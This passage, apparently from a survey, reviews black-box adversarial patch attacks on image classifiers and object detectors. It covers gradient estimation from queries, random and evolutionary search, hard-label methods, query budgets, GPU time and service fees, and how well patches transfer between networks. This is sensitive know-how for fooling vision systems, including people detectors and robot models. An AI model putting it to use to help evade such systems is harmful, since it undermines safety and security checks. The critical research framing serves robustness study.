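A query attack compares the target network's outputs instead of using its gradient. The attacker's program sends images with slightly different patches to the target and keeps the changes that bring the network closer to an error. Because the program optimises the patch on the target itself, the patch cannot overfit to a surrogate. But this takes hundreds, thousands or even millions of queries. Cao and colleagues note that so many queries usually cost a lot and easily raise alarms, and that most patch attacks on detectors rely on transfer instead.

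### Estimating a gradient from scores

Let $L(p)$ be a score that the target returns for an image with patch $p$, such as a detector's confidence that the image contains a person. The program chooses a direction $u$, which assigns a number to every colour value in the patch. It sends one image with the patch moved by $+s$ along $u$ and another with the patch moved by $-s$. The slope of the score in that direction is approximately

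$$\frac{L(p+s\,u)-L(p-s\,u)}{2s}$$

If the two scores are 0.78 and 0.84 and $s = 0.1$, the slope is (0.78 − 0.84)/0.2 = −0.3. Moving the patch along $u$ lowers the confidence, so an attacker who wants to hide the person takes a small step in that direction.

The simplest way to get a whole gradient is to change one colour value at a time. A colour patch of 300 by 300 pixels has 270,000 values, so a single gradient would take 540,000 queries, and an optimisation needs many gradients. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, instead used random directions that change all the values at once. The program measures the slopes along $n$ such directions and averages the directions, each multiplied by its slope:

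$$\hat g=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{L(p+s\,u_i)-L(p-s\,u_i)}{2s}\;u_i$$

For example, suppose the attacker again wants to raise the score of the earlier target, which has weights (2, −1, −1, 1), and the program draws the directions (1, 1, −1, 1) and (1, −1, −1, −1). The slope is 3 along both, so the estimate is (3, 0, −3, 0). After four queries, the attacker knows to raise the first input and lower the third, which the attacker had wrongly raised when relying on the surrogate. This gains $3e$, as much as the transfer attack did. With eight queries, two for each input, the attacker could find all four weights and gain the full $5e$.

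For a real patch, the estimate is much cruder. With $n$ random directions and $d$ colour values, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is about $\sqrt{n/(n+d)}$. For 50 directions and 270,000 values it is 0.014, so a step along the estimate changes the score only 1.4% as much as an equally long step along the true gradient. But each estimate takes only 100 queries. If the score changes roughly linearly, 75 such steps change it about as much as one step along the true gradient, and they take 7,500 queries instead of 540,000. The patch also drifts in many useless directions, but this matters less than it would for faint noise because a patch's colours can change freely.

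Using more directions per step improves each estimate but leaves fewer steps. In *Sparse-RS*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) tried using more directions in an attack that changes scattered pixels. The success rate stayed about the same, and the attack used more queries.

The number of queries also depends heavily on what the target returns. Ilyas and colleagues used faint noise to make an ImageNet classifier output a chosen class. They needed a median of 11,550 queries when they could see every score, 49,624 when they saw only the top label and its score, and about 2.7 million when they saw only the top label. At $2.40 per 1,000 queries, the price they give for one commercial service, the label-only attack would cost about $6,500.

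*BB-Patch* (Kumar, Gupta and Buduru, 2024) applied the same approach to universal patches for image classifiers. It used ZO-AdaMM, a zeroth-order optimiser, which needs only a function's values and not its gradient. ZO-AdaMM averages recent gradient estimates and adapts the step size for each colour value. On ImageNet, the patch lowered ResNet50's accuracy from 68.02% to 34.21%. The study gives no query count and no comparison with another query attack. Its pseudocode also subtracts the loss on the image without a patch from the loss with a shifted patch. That difference measures the effect of the whole patch rather than the effect of the small shift, so the pseudocode as printed does not estimate a slope.

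### Random search

Random search needs no gradient. The program makes a random change, queries the target, and keeps the change only if the loss improves. In Patch-RS, the version that Croce and colleagues designed for patches, the program starts with 1,000 random squares in extreme colours on a black background. In each round it recolours a randomly placed square inside the patch. The squares start large and shrink until the program changes only one colour value of one pixel. In untargeted attacks, the program tests a new position for the patch instead of a new pattern every fifth round.

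The group first made patches for single images, using 500 ImageNet photos of 224 by 224 pixels. The table gives success rates. Of the two competing methods, the gradient method adapts a white-box attack to use estimated gradients, and the other uses reinforcement learning to choose and place textures from a fixed collection.

| Goal, patch size and query limit | Target | Patch-RS | Estimated gradients | Reinforcement learning | Median queries, Patch-RS |
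|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any error, 20 × 20, 10,000 | VGG | 87.8% | 55.1% | 46.1% | 429 |
| Any error, 20 × 20, 10,000 | ResNet | 79.5% | 40.6% | 49.0% | 438 |
| Chosen class, 40 × 40, 50,000 | VGG | 72.7% | 23.9% | 5.1% | 14,407 |
| Chosen class, 40 × 40, 50,000 | ResNet | 55.6% | 18.4% | 6.0% | 34,775 |

Forcing a chosen class took far more queries, even though the patch was four times as large.

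Each of these patches had to fool the target in only one image, at the position the search had found. To make a universal patch, Croce and colleagues tested every change on 30 images, with the patch at a random position in each, and drew new images and positions every 10,000 rounds. Their 50-by-50-pixel patches made VGG output the chosen class in 70.8% of attempts on new images, compared with 45.8% for patches made with ZO-AdaMM and 35.1% for those made with a simpler gradient estimate.

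A patch transferred from ResNet succeeded in only 3.3% of attempts, so querying worked much better than basic transfer. But the transfer attack used one surrogate and none of the methods designed to prevent overfitting.

### Evolutionary search

Patch-RS produces brightly coloured squares that are easy to see. In *CamoPatch* (2023), Williams and Li wanted patches that resemble the part of the image they cover, so they built each one from 100 semi-transparent circles. Seven numbers describe each circle (its position, radius, colour and transparency), so the program searches over 700 numbers instead of the 4,800 colour values in a 40-by-40-pixel patch.

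The method is a simple evolutionary strategy with one parent and one child. The program randomly changes the circles' properties, queries the target, and keeps the better version. If both versions fool the classifier, it keeps the one that looks more like the original image.

While searching for a position, the program sometimes accepts a worse one so that it does not get stuck. It does this with probability $\exp(-d/T)$, where $d$ is how much worse the loss is and $T$ is 300 divided by the number of rounds so far. For $d = 0.2$, the probability is 94% after 100 rounds but only 4% after 5,000. This technique, called simulated annealing, raised the success rate by 4 percentage points on two adversarially trained classifiers but made almost no difference on two ordinary ones.

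With 10,000 queries per image, the method caused errors on 90.0% of images for ResNet-50 and 92.0% for the transformer ViT-B/16, compared with 84.1% and 81.0% for Patch-RS. Patch-RS did slightly better on VGG-16, but the difference was not statistically significant. The patches looked so similar to what they covered that hiding part of the object can hardly explain the errors.

The transformer result contrasts with Kumar and Agarwal's test, in which universal patches made on old CNNs lowered ViT-B/16's accuracy by only about 2 points. Querying a transformer directly evidently exposes weaknesses that those patches did not exploit, although making a patch for a single image is also much easier than making a universal one.

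### Searching the inputs of an image generator

Another way to reduce the number of values is to make the patch with an image generator, as GenAP did for faces using a surrogate's gradients. *Patch of Invisibility* (Lapid, Mizrahi and Sipper, 2023) used BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet photos that turns a list of 120 numbers into a picture. By the paper's count, a search over pixels would involve 196,608 values. In the formula above, 50 random directions give a cosine of about 0.54 for 120 values but only 0.016 for 196,608.

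In each round, the program tests up to 110 random variations of the list on the detector and moves the list towards those that best hide people. Other terms in the loss keep the picture smooth and recognisable as an object of a particular class. The researchers placed the resulting universal patch on people's clothing in INRIA photos. They gave every query attack the same nominal budget of 110,000 queries. The table gives the lowest average precision for detecting people that each method achieved.

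| Detector | No patch | Generator, estimated gradients | Generator, random search | Pixels, estimated gradients | Sparse-RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-YOLOv3 | 100.0 | 23.2 | 68.2 | 77.7 | 41.6 |
| Tiny-YOLOv4 | 93.0 | 16.3 | 67.1 | 77.9 | 47.1 |
| YOLOv5s | 94.0 | 28.6 | 53.5 | 71.8 | 63.0 |
| SSD | 72.4 | 37.2 | 61.9 | 67.2 | 64.0 |
| DETR (transformer) | 95.4 | 57.3 | 87.0 | 87.7 | 82.2 |

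Combining the generator with estimated gradients worked much better than using the generator with plain random search or estimating gradients over the pixels. The margin over Sparse-RS may be somewhat too large, because Lapid and colleagues chose the best of eight settings for their own method but used default settings for Sparse-RS.

In a survey of 40 people, the patches also looked more natural on average than patches from two white-box methods. All the attack tests were digital.

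### When the target returns only a label

When the network returns only a label, most small changes to a patch have no visible effect, because the label changes only when the image crosses a boundary between classes. One solution is to start with a patch that already causes a misclassification. According to Williams and Li, the hard-label attack in *Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack* (2023) pastes part of a photo of another class onto the image, then adjusts the pasted region's coordinates to make it smaller while the image stays misclassified. It uses differential evolution, which combines and mutates a population of candidates and keeps the best. This produces a patch for one image.

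*Hard-label Black-box Universal Adversarial Patch Attack* (Tao, An and colleagues, 2023) describes HARDBEAT, a method for making patches that each work on many images. It uses the number of fooled images as a rough score. If a change to the patch raises that number from 31 to 34 out of 100, the change is probably an improvement, even though the network gives no confidence with its answers.

To find a direction in which to change the patch, the program adds several random disturbances to it. For each image, it scores a disturbance +1 if the image receives the chosen label and −1 if not, then subtracts the average score to get the disturbance's weight. If only the first of four disturbances succeeds, the average is −0.5, so the first gets a weight of 1.5 and the others get −0.5 each. The estimated direction therefore points towards the first disturbance and away from the rest. Directions from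 different images can largely cancel out, so the program gives more influence to images for which the results are improving. In one example, turning "cat" into "dog", this extra influence raised the success rate from 20.9% to 80.1%.

The program also stores earlier patches. At some steps it returns to one of the best, or blends it with a similar successful patch, which helps when the search has stopped finding improvements.

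Tao and colleagues allowed 50,000 queries on most datasets and used 100 images from one class to make a patch that causes the network to assign another chosen class. Each patch is therefore universal only for images of the first class. The table shows how many of CIFAR-10's 90 such class pairs reached each success rate on a ResNet18, with patches covering 4.79% of the image. HopSkipJump is an earlier hard-label attack on single images, and the researchers adapted both rival attacks to this task.

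| Method | Above 90% | Above 50% | Above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARDBEAT | 7 | 25 | 60 |
| HopSkipJump | 0 | 7 | 14 |
| Sparse-RS, with labels only | 3 | 9 | 23 |

HARDBEAT was clearly the best of the three, but it still failed to fool the network on most images for 65 of the 90 pairs.

The researchers also trained classifiers of house-number digits on two commercial platforms, Microsoft Azure and Clarifai, and attacked them with only 240 queries per patch. HARDBEAT's average success rate was 74% on each platform, compared with HopSkipJump's 60% on Azure and 53% on Clarifai. Each average covers ten pairs of digits, and seven of the Clarifai pairs had "4" as the chosen class. On one of the group's own digit classifiers, HARDBEAT exceeded 50% for only 34 of the 90 pairs, even with 50,000 queries, so the pairs tested on the platforms were probably easier than average.

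### Choosing place, texture and size together

MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, also let the program choose the patch's size. Their method, PatchBandit, makes a patch for one image using the detector's confidence scores. It divides the image into a grid and predicts how much a patch in each cell would lower the confidence. To choose a cell, it randomly draws one plausible version of the prediction model and takes the best cell under that version (Thompson sampling). This way it also tests uncertain positions instead of always choosing the cell with the best prediction. It then improves the texture with estimated gradients and enlarges the patch only if progress stops.

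An attack counts as successful if the confidence in the image's top class falls by at least 0.25 and ends at 0.10 or lower. The success rate was 77.5% on YOLOv5, 89.7% on Faster R-CNN and 59.1% on YOLOS, a transformer. The median patch covered 8.32% of the image for YOLOv5 and YOLOS but only 0.92% for Faster R-CNN.

It is unclear how many queries PatchBandit needs, because the study reports conflicting medians. For YOLOv5, the median is 1,079 in one table but 49 in another table and in the text. For Faster R-CNN, the two figures are 177 and 8. The study's claim that PatchBandit needs over a thousand times fewer queries than Lapid and colleagues used holds only for the lower figure, and it compares a patch for one image with a universal patch. The study did not test any rival method under the same conditions, so it does not show that PatchBandit is better than, for example, Patch-RS.

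Some of the success may also come from the patch covering the object. The features that guide the placement include overlap with the object's true box, although leaving them out did not reduce the success rate. There was no control patch. If the lower query counts are right, a fixed patch of 160 by 160 pixels succeeded on YOLOv5 after a median of six queries, which gives little opportunity to improve a random texture. The physical test consisted of four reported views of bottles from about half a metre away. In two of them, YOLOv5 still output "bottle", though with the wrong box.

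### What counts as a query?

Published query counts are hard to compare because each universal patch has to be tested on several images, and some studies count every image as a query while others count every tested patch.

| Method | Feedback | One patch is for | Published figure | Images sent to the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch-RS, Croce and colleagues | Scores | One image | Up to 10,000 or 50,000 queries | The same |
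| Universal Patch-RS, Croce and colleagues | Scores | Many images | 100,000 rounds | 3 million |
| CamoPatch, Williams and Li | Scores | One image | 10,000 queries | The same |
| BB-Patch, Kumar and colleagues | Scores | Many images | None | Unknown |
| Generator search, Lapid and colleagues | Scores | People in many images | 110,000 queries | 110,000 times the images per test |
| HARDBEAT, Tao and colleagues | Labels | Images of one class | 50,000 queries | Evidently the same |
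| PatchBandit, MohajerAnsari and colleagues | Scores | One image | Median of 49 or 1,079 on YOLOv5 | Unclear |

In the main text, Croce and colleagues call their limit of 100,000 for universal patches a "total query budget", but according to their appendix, each round takes 30 queries. For the generator search, testing each patch on 100 photos would mean 11 million images.

The difference may also explain why Sparse-RS did so badly in HARDBEAT's comparison. If Sparse-RS had to test every candidate on all 100 images, 50,000 queries would allow only 500 candidates, whereas Croce and colleagues' own universal attack tested 100,000.

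### Do these patches work on other networks?

A patch tuned by queries can overfit to its target, just as a transferred patch can overfit to its surrogate. Two of the studies tested their patches on other networks.

Kumar and colleagues made a patch on each of three classifiers and tested each patch on all three. The table shows the classifiers' remaining accuracy, with results in bold where a patch was tested on the classifier it was made on.

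| Patch made on | ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | VGG16, CIFAR-10 | MobileNet, CIFAR-10 | ResNet50, ImageNet | VGG16, ImageNet | MobileNet, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | **63.11%** | 63.83% | 63.03% | **34.21%** | 34.22% | 34.21% |
| VGG16 | 52.23% | **53.75%** | 52.07% | 35.88% | **35.88%** | 35.21% |
| MobileNet | 47.15% | 47.12% | **49.48%** | 35.92% | 35.88% | **35.92%** |
| No patch | 91.51% | 86.52% | 85.15% | 68.02% | 64.06% | 68.20% |

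The researchers take this as evidence that the patch is independent of the architecture, but the results are suspiciously similar across networks. On ImageNet, the ResNet50 patch left three different networks with accuracies within 0.01 points of one another, although their accuracies without a patch differed by up to 4 points. On CIFAR-10, the VGG16 and MobileNet patches were slightly less effective against their own target networks than against the others. This may be because the patches worked mostly by hiding part of the image, and the study had no control patch to rule this out.

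The detectors in Lapid and colleagues' experiment differed much more. The numbers are again average precision, for the patches from the generator search.

| Patch made on | Tiny-YOLOv3 | Tiny-YOLOv4 | YOLOv5s | SSD | DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-YOLOv3 | **23.2** | 50.9 | 36.0 | 41.6 | 77.7 |
| Tiny-YOLOv4 | 31.4 | **16.3** | 36.4 | 51.9 | 80.2 |
| YOLOv5s | 41.2 | 57.7 | **28.6** | 59.3 | 77.1 |
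| SSD | 48.7 | 50.1 | 46.3 | **37.2** | 76.7 |
| DETR | 45.6 | 44.1 | 45.8 | 56.0 | **57.3** |
| Random search over pixels | 79.6 | 79.6 | 73.6 | 67.4 | 88.7 |
| No patch | 100.0 | 93.0 | 94.0 | 72.4 | 95.4 |

On every detector, the most effective patch was the one made by querying that detector. There was no plain control patch here either, but the patches made by random search over the pixels can serve as a rough substitute, because that search was among the least effective. After subtracting their effect, the Tiny-YOLOv3 patch did 84% as much damage to YOLOv5s as YOLOv5s's own patch did. The same comparison gave 85% for SSD, but only 45% for Tiny-YOLOv4 and 35% for DETR.

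Lapid and colleagues attribute the transfer to YOLOv5s to weaknesses that YOLO detectors share, but that does not explain why the Tiny-YOLOv3 patch kept more of its effect on SSD than on Tiny-YOLOv4. The DETR results better fit the earlier pattern of weak transfer from CNNs to transformers. Patches made on the other four detectors lowered DETR's score only to between 76.7 and 80.2, while the patch made on DETR itself lowered it to 57.3.

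## How many hours does it take to generate a patch?

Reported times for a single patch range from 12 minutes to 49 hours. A transfer attack with one surrogate runs the same optimisation as a white-box attack but on a different network, so it takes about as long. More surrogates, larger images and bigger image collections add time. The time for a query attack depends mostly on how fast the target network returns outputs, and studies usually report the number of queries instead of hours.

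### Reported times

Bayer and colleagues (2026) needed about 3.5 hours to generate each patch on an RTX 4090, a high-end consumer graphics processor (GPU). Each patch took 150 passes over INRIA's roughly 600 training photos. They consider this slow and attribute it to a technical limitation in their optimisation procedure, so better software could probably generate the same patch faster.

In *IPG*, Lee, Na and colleagues (2025) took 49.4 hours on the same type of GPU to make one white-box patch that hides objects from a version of YOLOv5. They used 23,453 photos, about 39 times as many as Bayer and colleagues. Their own faster method made 25 patches in 112.55 hours, or 4.5 hours each. It optimises a patch on a random sample of the photos, saves it, and then continues optimising it on a new sample.

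The faster patches were weaker. The detector missed 66.9% of objects with the slow patch and an average of 60.0% with the faster ones. Without any patch, its recall was 59.6%, so it already missed about 40%. If these figures are comparable, the faster patches caused about three quarters as many additional misses as the slow patch.

Patches for image classifiers can be much quicker to make. Labarbarie and colleagues timed nine methods with one surrogate on an A100, a data-centre GPU. Their optimal-transport patches took 19 or 20 minutes, and Brown and colleagues' older method also took 20. The slowest method took 66 minutes because it trains two networks alongside the patch.

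Tao and colleagues compared GRAPHITE, a hard-label query attack, with HARDBEAT. GRAPHITE took about 12 minutes to generate a patch that makes the model mistake one class of road sign for another. All 1,806 pairs of classes would have taken 15 days, so they tested only 200.

Two recent papers on attacking robot-control models report the number of optimisation steps. *DRIFT* (2026) optimises a patch using the robot model itself, while *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) uses the open vision-language model from which the robot model was developed. The table does not convert steps, passes or queries into hours, because that would require knowing how long each one takes.

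| Study | Attack | Patch | Networks used | Images | Reported cost of one patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, ordinary method | White-box | Hides objects | 1 | 23,453 | 49.4 hours, RTX 4090 |
| Lee and colleagues, faster method | White-box | Hides objects | 1 | Samples of the 23,453 | 4.5 hours on average, RTX 4090 |
| Bayer and colleagues, 2026 | White-box, then tested on 21 other detectors | Hides people | 1 | About 600 | 3.5 hours, RTX 4090 |
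| *DRIFT* | White-box | Disrupts a robot | 1 | 696 | 500 steps, RTX 3090 |
| Labarbarie and colleagues | Transfer | Produces a chosen class | 1 | 40,000 | 19 to 20 minutes, A100 |
| Bayer and colleagues, 2024 | Transfer | Hides people | 1 | About 600 | 100 passes |
| Zhu and colleagues | Transfer | Hides objects | 2 | About 600 | 1,000 passes |
| *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* | Transfer | Disrupts a robot | 1 | Robot camera frames | 3,500 steps |
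| GRAPHITE, tested by Tao and colleagues | Hard-label query | Produces a chosen class | Target only | 50 | 12 minutes, about 54,000 queries |
| HARDBEAT, Tao and colleagues | Hard-label query | Produces a chosen class | Target only | 50 or 100 | 25,000 or 50,000 queries |
| Lapid and colleagues | Score-based query | Hides people | Target only | Photos of single people | 110,000 candidate patches |
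| MohajerAnsari and colleagues | Score-based query | Hides one object | Target only | 1 | Median of 49 or 1,079 queries on YOLOv5 |

### Computing time for white-box and transfer patches

Let $E$ be the number of passes over the data, $N$ the number of images, $M$ the number of surrogates and $r$ the number of images that one network processes per second, including the calculation of the gradient. Then

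$$\text{hours}=\frac{E\times N\times M}{3600\times r}$$

For a white-box patch, $M$ is 1 and the network is the target itself.

For example, making 1,000 passes over 600 images at 50 images per second takes 12,000 seconds, or 3.3 hours, with one surrogate. Running four surrogates in turn takes 13.3 hours. An attacker with four GPUs could run them side by side in a little over 3.3 hours, but the total amount of computing would be the same.

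The reported times imply that Bayer and colleagues processed about 7 images per second to make their patch. Lee and colleagues processed about 26 per second for their slow patch, assuming it took 200 passes, as each round of their faster method did. The slow patch therefore took 14 times as long as Bayer and colleagues' mainly because Lee and colleagues processed more images.

Labarbarie and colleagues describe a run as 100,000 steps with 50 images each. To finish that in 20 minutes, the GPU would have to process almost 4,200 images per second. That is surprisingly fast for the larger networks in the study, even though classifiers are faster than detectors. The timed runs may have been shorter than the described procedure, so 20 minutes is better treated as a low estimate.

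Speed depends on the network and the size of the images. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025), which creates adversarial examples that imitate natural damage, found that attacks consistently took longer on the transformer ViT-B than on the small CNN ResNet-18. Cao and colleagues note that a 1,920 by 1,208 image from a driving dataset has about 46 times as many pixels as a 224 by 224 image. For a CNN, training time should grow roughly in proportion to the number of pixels, although they say it grows exponentially. Proportional growth would turn the 3.3 hours in the example into about 150. Large images also use more GPU memory, so fewer fit into each step. Cao and colleagues therefore optimised their patches on smaller images and used the driving images only for testing.

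Adding surrogates does not always lengthen an attack as much as the formula predicts. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) varied which surrogates were used at each step of an attack that adds noise to the whole image. With all four networks in every step, the attack took 5.4 minutes and 18.4 GB of memory. With two per step, it took 3.1 minutes and 11.2 GB, and the average success rate fell only from 45.2% to 44.4%. Patch attacks could use the same technique, but the study did not test them.

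The gain from another surrogate may also be too small to justify the time. Zhu and colleagues found that a third detector lowered the average mAP only from 28.32 to 27.65. They kept two because optimising with the third took much more computation.

### Computing time for query patches

For a query attack, let $K$ be the number of candidate patches, $n$ the number of images on which the program tests each one, and $q$ the number of queries the target answers per second:

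$$\text{hours}=\frac{K\times n}{3600\times q}$$

The total number of queries is $K\times n$. For example, 100,000 queries take 2.8 hours at 10 per second and 27.8 hours at one per second. GRAPHITE made 54,000 queries in 12 minutes, or about 75 per second, but its target was a classifier of small images that the researchers ran themselves.

The number of images per candidate can affect the total time more than the query speed does. With 100 photos per candidate, Lapid and colleagues' search would need 11 million queries, which would take almost 13 days at 10 per second. Running several copies of the target model would shorten this, because the 110 candidates in each of the 1,000 rounds can be tested independently. The rounds must still run in sequence, because each starts from the result of the last.

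An attacker can stop early and accept a weaker patch, but the number of queries this saves varies between class pairs. Tao and colleagues examined pairs of CIFAR-10 classes for which HARDBEAT eventually worked well. For half of them, 10,000 queries were enough for a success rate above 70%. For the pair "frog" to "dog", the rate was 60% after 25,000 queries and 95% after 50,000.

### Costs beyond one successful run

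The time to generate one patch leaves out much of the work of developing an attack. *ARMOR++* (2026), an attack that adds noise to whole images to fool deepfake detectors, takes about 75 seconds per image on an RTX 4090. The study's 4,218 runs took about 88 GPU-hours, plus 30 for the language models that help to adjust the attack. Comparisons with other methods, tests of defences and other experiments brought the total to about 540 GPU-hours. An attacker would need to repeat only some of this testing to find out which method works.

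Training surrogates can take far longer than the attack. According to *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025), an earlier method for whole-image noise needs about 69.6 hours to train each of its four surrogates, or 278 hours in total. More than half of that time is spent measuring the networks' accuracy after each pass. The method introduced in the 2025 paper makes an adversarial image in under a second.

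Lapid and colleagues cite the resources needed to train surrogates as a reason to prefer query attacks. That argument applies when the attacker must imitate an unusual target. For common tasks, an attacker can download trained networks, as Bayer and colleagues did for all 28 detectors in their 2024 study. Lapid and colleagues' attack also uses a downloaded, pretrained image generator and classifier.

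Public photo collections have enough images for many patches, but an attack on an unusual class may require collecting new ones. Using fewer images can weaken the patch. With 10 images, HARDBEAT exceeded a 50% success rate for 12 of the 90 CIFAR-10 class pairs, compared with 25 pairs when it used 100 images.

Discarded runs add to the time it takes to generate a patch. Labarbarie and colleagues ran each optimisation with three learning rates, which set the step size, and kept the best patch. At 20 minutes per run, each published patch took about an hour. Generating patches with one method for nine classes and ten surrogates would take 270 runs, or 90 hours. If each of Lapid and colleagues' eight settings ran for 1,000 rounds, the best result on a detector required 640,000 candidate patches, not 110,000.

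Printing and physical trials take people's time, which the studies do not report in hours. TriPatch, the attack on pedestrian detectors, involved 180 physical trials. If each took two minutes, the trials would have taken six hours, longer than Bayer and colleagues needed to compute a patch. If a printed patch fails, the attacker may also have to return to the optimisation.

### Spreading the cost over many uses

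A universal patch needs only one optimisation, however many images or objects the attacker uses it on. If a patch takes 3.5 hours to make and appears on 1,000 people, the computing time is 12.6 seconds per person. Further copies only need printing. An attack that makes a new patch for every image has to repeat the optimisation each time.

A universal patch does not always need fewer queries, however. MohajerAnsari and colleagues' attack needs 1,079 queries per image on YOLOv5, the higher of their two published medians. A universal patch that takes 11 million queries would use fewer per image only after about 10,000 images, or about 224,000 if the lower median of 49 queries is used. This comparison ignores differences in success rates, and it applies only when the attacker can compute a new patch for each scene, which someone wearing a printed patch past a camera usually cannot do.

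One patch can also be used against several targets. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* used a single patch, made on the vision-language model Prismatic-7B, to attack two robot models developed from it, OpenVLA and UniVLA. Another robot model, π0.5, required two patches because it receives images from two cameras.

A patch generator is a network that takes time to train but can then produce each new adversarial pattern with one quick calculation instead of a new optimisation. Bayer and colleagues cite earlier work in which such a generator produced adversarial examples for detectors significantly faster than the method it was compared with. If training a generator took 100 hours and each patch then took one second, while ordinary optimisation took 20 minutes per patch, the generator would save time after about 300 patches. This would suit somebody who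 needs many different patches, for example to train a more robust detector, but would be wasteful for a single poster. The generator in Lapid and colleagues' attack does not save this time, because the attack has to search the generator's inputs again for every new patch.

### Limits and fees of remote services

The attacker's computing power matters much less when the target is a remote service, because a faster GPU does not make the service answer faster. The service's owner can also limit the number of queries or charge for them. With a limit of 1,000 queries a day, for example, 100,000 queries would take 100 days.

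The table shows how time and fees grow with the number of queries. The fees are only illustrative because they are based on the price of $2.40 per 1,000 queries that Ilyas and colleagues gave for one commercial service in 2018. One query per second is also about the average pace of the project noRecognition, which reports 31.7 million tests in a year.

| Queries | Example | Time at 10 per second | Time at 1 per second | Fee |
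|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | HARDBEAT on Azure and Clarifai | 24 seconds | 4 minutes | $0.58 |
| 50,000 | HARDBEAT on most local classifiers | 1.4 hours | 13.9 hours | $120 |
| 100,000 | The illustration above | 2.8 hours | 27.8 hours | $240 |
| 3 million | Universal Patch-RS | 3.5 days | 34.7 days | $7,200 |
| 11 million | Generator search with 100 photos | 12.7 days | 127 days | $26,400 |

Tao and colleagues note that online services prevent excessive queries, so they cut their budget to 240 queries on Azure and Clarifai. That let them test a patch on 10 images only 24 times, which was enough for simple digit classifiers. A universal patch against a detector or a large classifier may need thousands of times as many queries. An attacker with a good surrogate model can do most of that work locally and use the few permitted queries to check the finished patch.

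## How much does a patch lose when the network is unknown?

The loss depends mostly on how closely the surrogate resembles the target. When the attacker lacks only the trained weights, a patch often keeps more than 90% of its white-box effect. When the architecture is unknown too, ratios calculated from published scores range from a sixth of the white-box damage to slightly more than the full amount. Query attacks on CNN detectors keep roughly 80% to 95% of the white-box effect. Some published results give much higher ratios, but those come from comparisons with weak white-box patches.

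### What makes a comparison fair

Measuring the loss requires testing a white-box patch and a black-box patch on the same network. *Generating Adversarial yet Inconspicuous Patches with a Single Image* (2020) reports white-box success on one classifier, InceptionV3, and black-box success on others. For photos of zebras, the rates were 98.53% on InceptionV3, 99.36% on GoogLeNet and 85.58% on MNASNet. Neither the 13-point drop on MNASNet nor the slight rise on GoogLeNet can be attributed to the attacker's ignorance of the network, because some networks are easier to fool than others. Separating the two effects on MNASNet would require a white-box patch made on that network. The original toaster experiment has a milder form of this problem, because Brown and colleagues averaged their white-box ensemble result over five classifiers but tested the black-box patch on one.

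For a fair comparison, the images and the patch's size and position must also match. Size matters a lot because a very small patch may fail on an unknown network, while a very large one may succeed on almost any. *PatchAttack* (2020), which introduced a query attack based on reinforcement learning, points out that the patches Brown and colleagues trained on four networks rarely fooled the fifth when they covered less than 10% of the image.

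A control patch also needs to be tested on each target. In *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams*, the smallest and largest detectors in one family differed by about 20 points of average precision when people wore an unoptimised pattern. Suppose such a control leaves a large detector at 70 and a small one at 50, and an optimised patch lowers both to 30. The optimisation accounts for 40 points on the large detector and 20 on the small one.

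A fair comparison states the budget each attack was given. Researchers often give competing attacks the same number of optimisation steps, but Suya and colleagues argue that an attacker cares about time. They compared two transfer attacks that add noise to the whole image. One did slightly better when each ran for 100 steps, but the other ran nearly twice as fast and did better when each had 30 minutes per batch. Comparisons of query attacks also need a query limit, with queries counted the same way for every attack. *STROKE* (2026), which presents a score-based query attack, puts rival results copied from an earlier paper in one table and its own reruns in another. Only the reruns use the same images, hardware and method of counting queries.

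A transfer attacker has to choose the final patch without seeing how the target responds. Suya and colleagues found that noise attacks fooled the surrogates almost immediately, while success on the target was still low and rising. Against one adversarially trained target, success peaked after about ten steps, although the surrogates' loss kept improving for the attacker until the end. If a researcher tests the output of every step, or of several surrogates, on the target and reports the best, the result relies on information that a pure transfer attacker cannot have.

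### RAND's experiment on the attacker's knowledge

Zhang and colleagues, at the US research organisation RAND, tested five levels of knowledge against one target. They trained a simple CNN on CIFAR-10 until it classified 73% of the pictures correctly. They then attacked it with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every colour value by the same small amount $\varepsilon$ in a single step:

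$$x' = x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big)$$

$J$ is the loss for the correct label $y$. The white-box attacker computed the gradient on the target, while the other four computed it on a surrogate they had trained with whatever they knew.

| What the attacker lacked | Accuracy left | Points lost | Retained effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (white-box) | 8% | 65 | 1.00 |
| Weights | 10% | 63 | 0.97 |
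| Weights and training data | 15% | 58 | 0.89 |
| Weights and architecture | 16% | 57 | 0.88 |
| Weights, training data and architecture | 18% | 55 | 0.85 |

The patch lost 2 points when the attacker didn't know the network's weights. It lost 5 more when the attacker also didn't know the data, 6 more when the attacker also didn't know the architecture, and 8 more when the attacker knew neither. Since 8 is less than the sum of 5 and 6, the two losses partly overlapped. The one-point difference between data and architecture is too small to rank them, because the report gives a single result for each case and another training run could reverse the order.

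The figure of 55/65, or about 85%, is a poor guide to patches because the attack altered every pixel of images that were only 32 by 32 pixels. Zhang and colleagues also tested printed patches, but the attacker had complete knowledge of the target, so those tests provide no comparison with patches used against an unknown network.

The black-box attacker's guesses, though wrong, were also close to correct. According to the main text, the target had 64 hidden layers and the surrogate 32, while a note describes the target as a three-layer CNN. Either way, both networks were simple CNNs, which differ much less than a CNN and a transformer do. The researchers suggest that CIFAR-10 is so uniform that a surrogate trained on separate data may have closely resembled the target. Heavily blurring the surrogate's training pictures raised the target's accuracy under attack from 18% to 20%, which lowers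 the retained effect to 0.82.

The white-box attack was weak as well, because it took only one step. An attack with many small steps might have reduced accuracy to zero, a loss of 73 points. If the black-box loss had stayed at 55 points, the retained effect would then have been 0.75.

### Transferred patches against white-box patches

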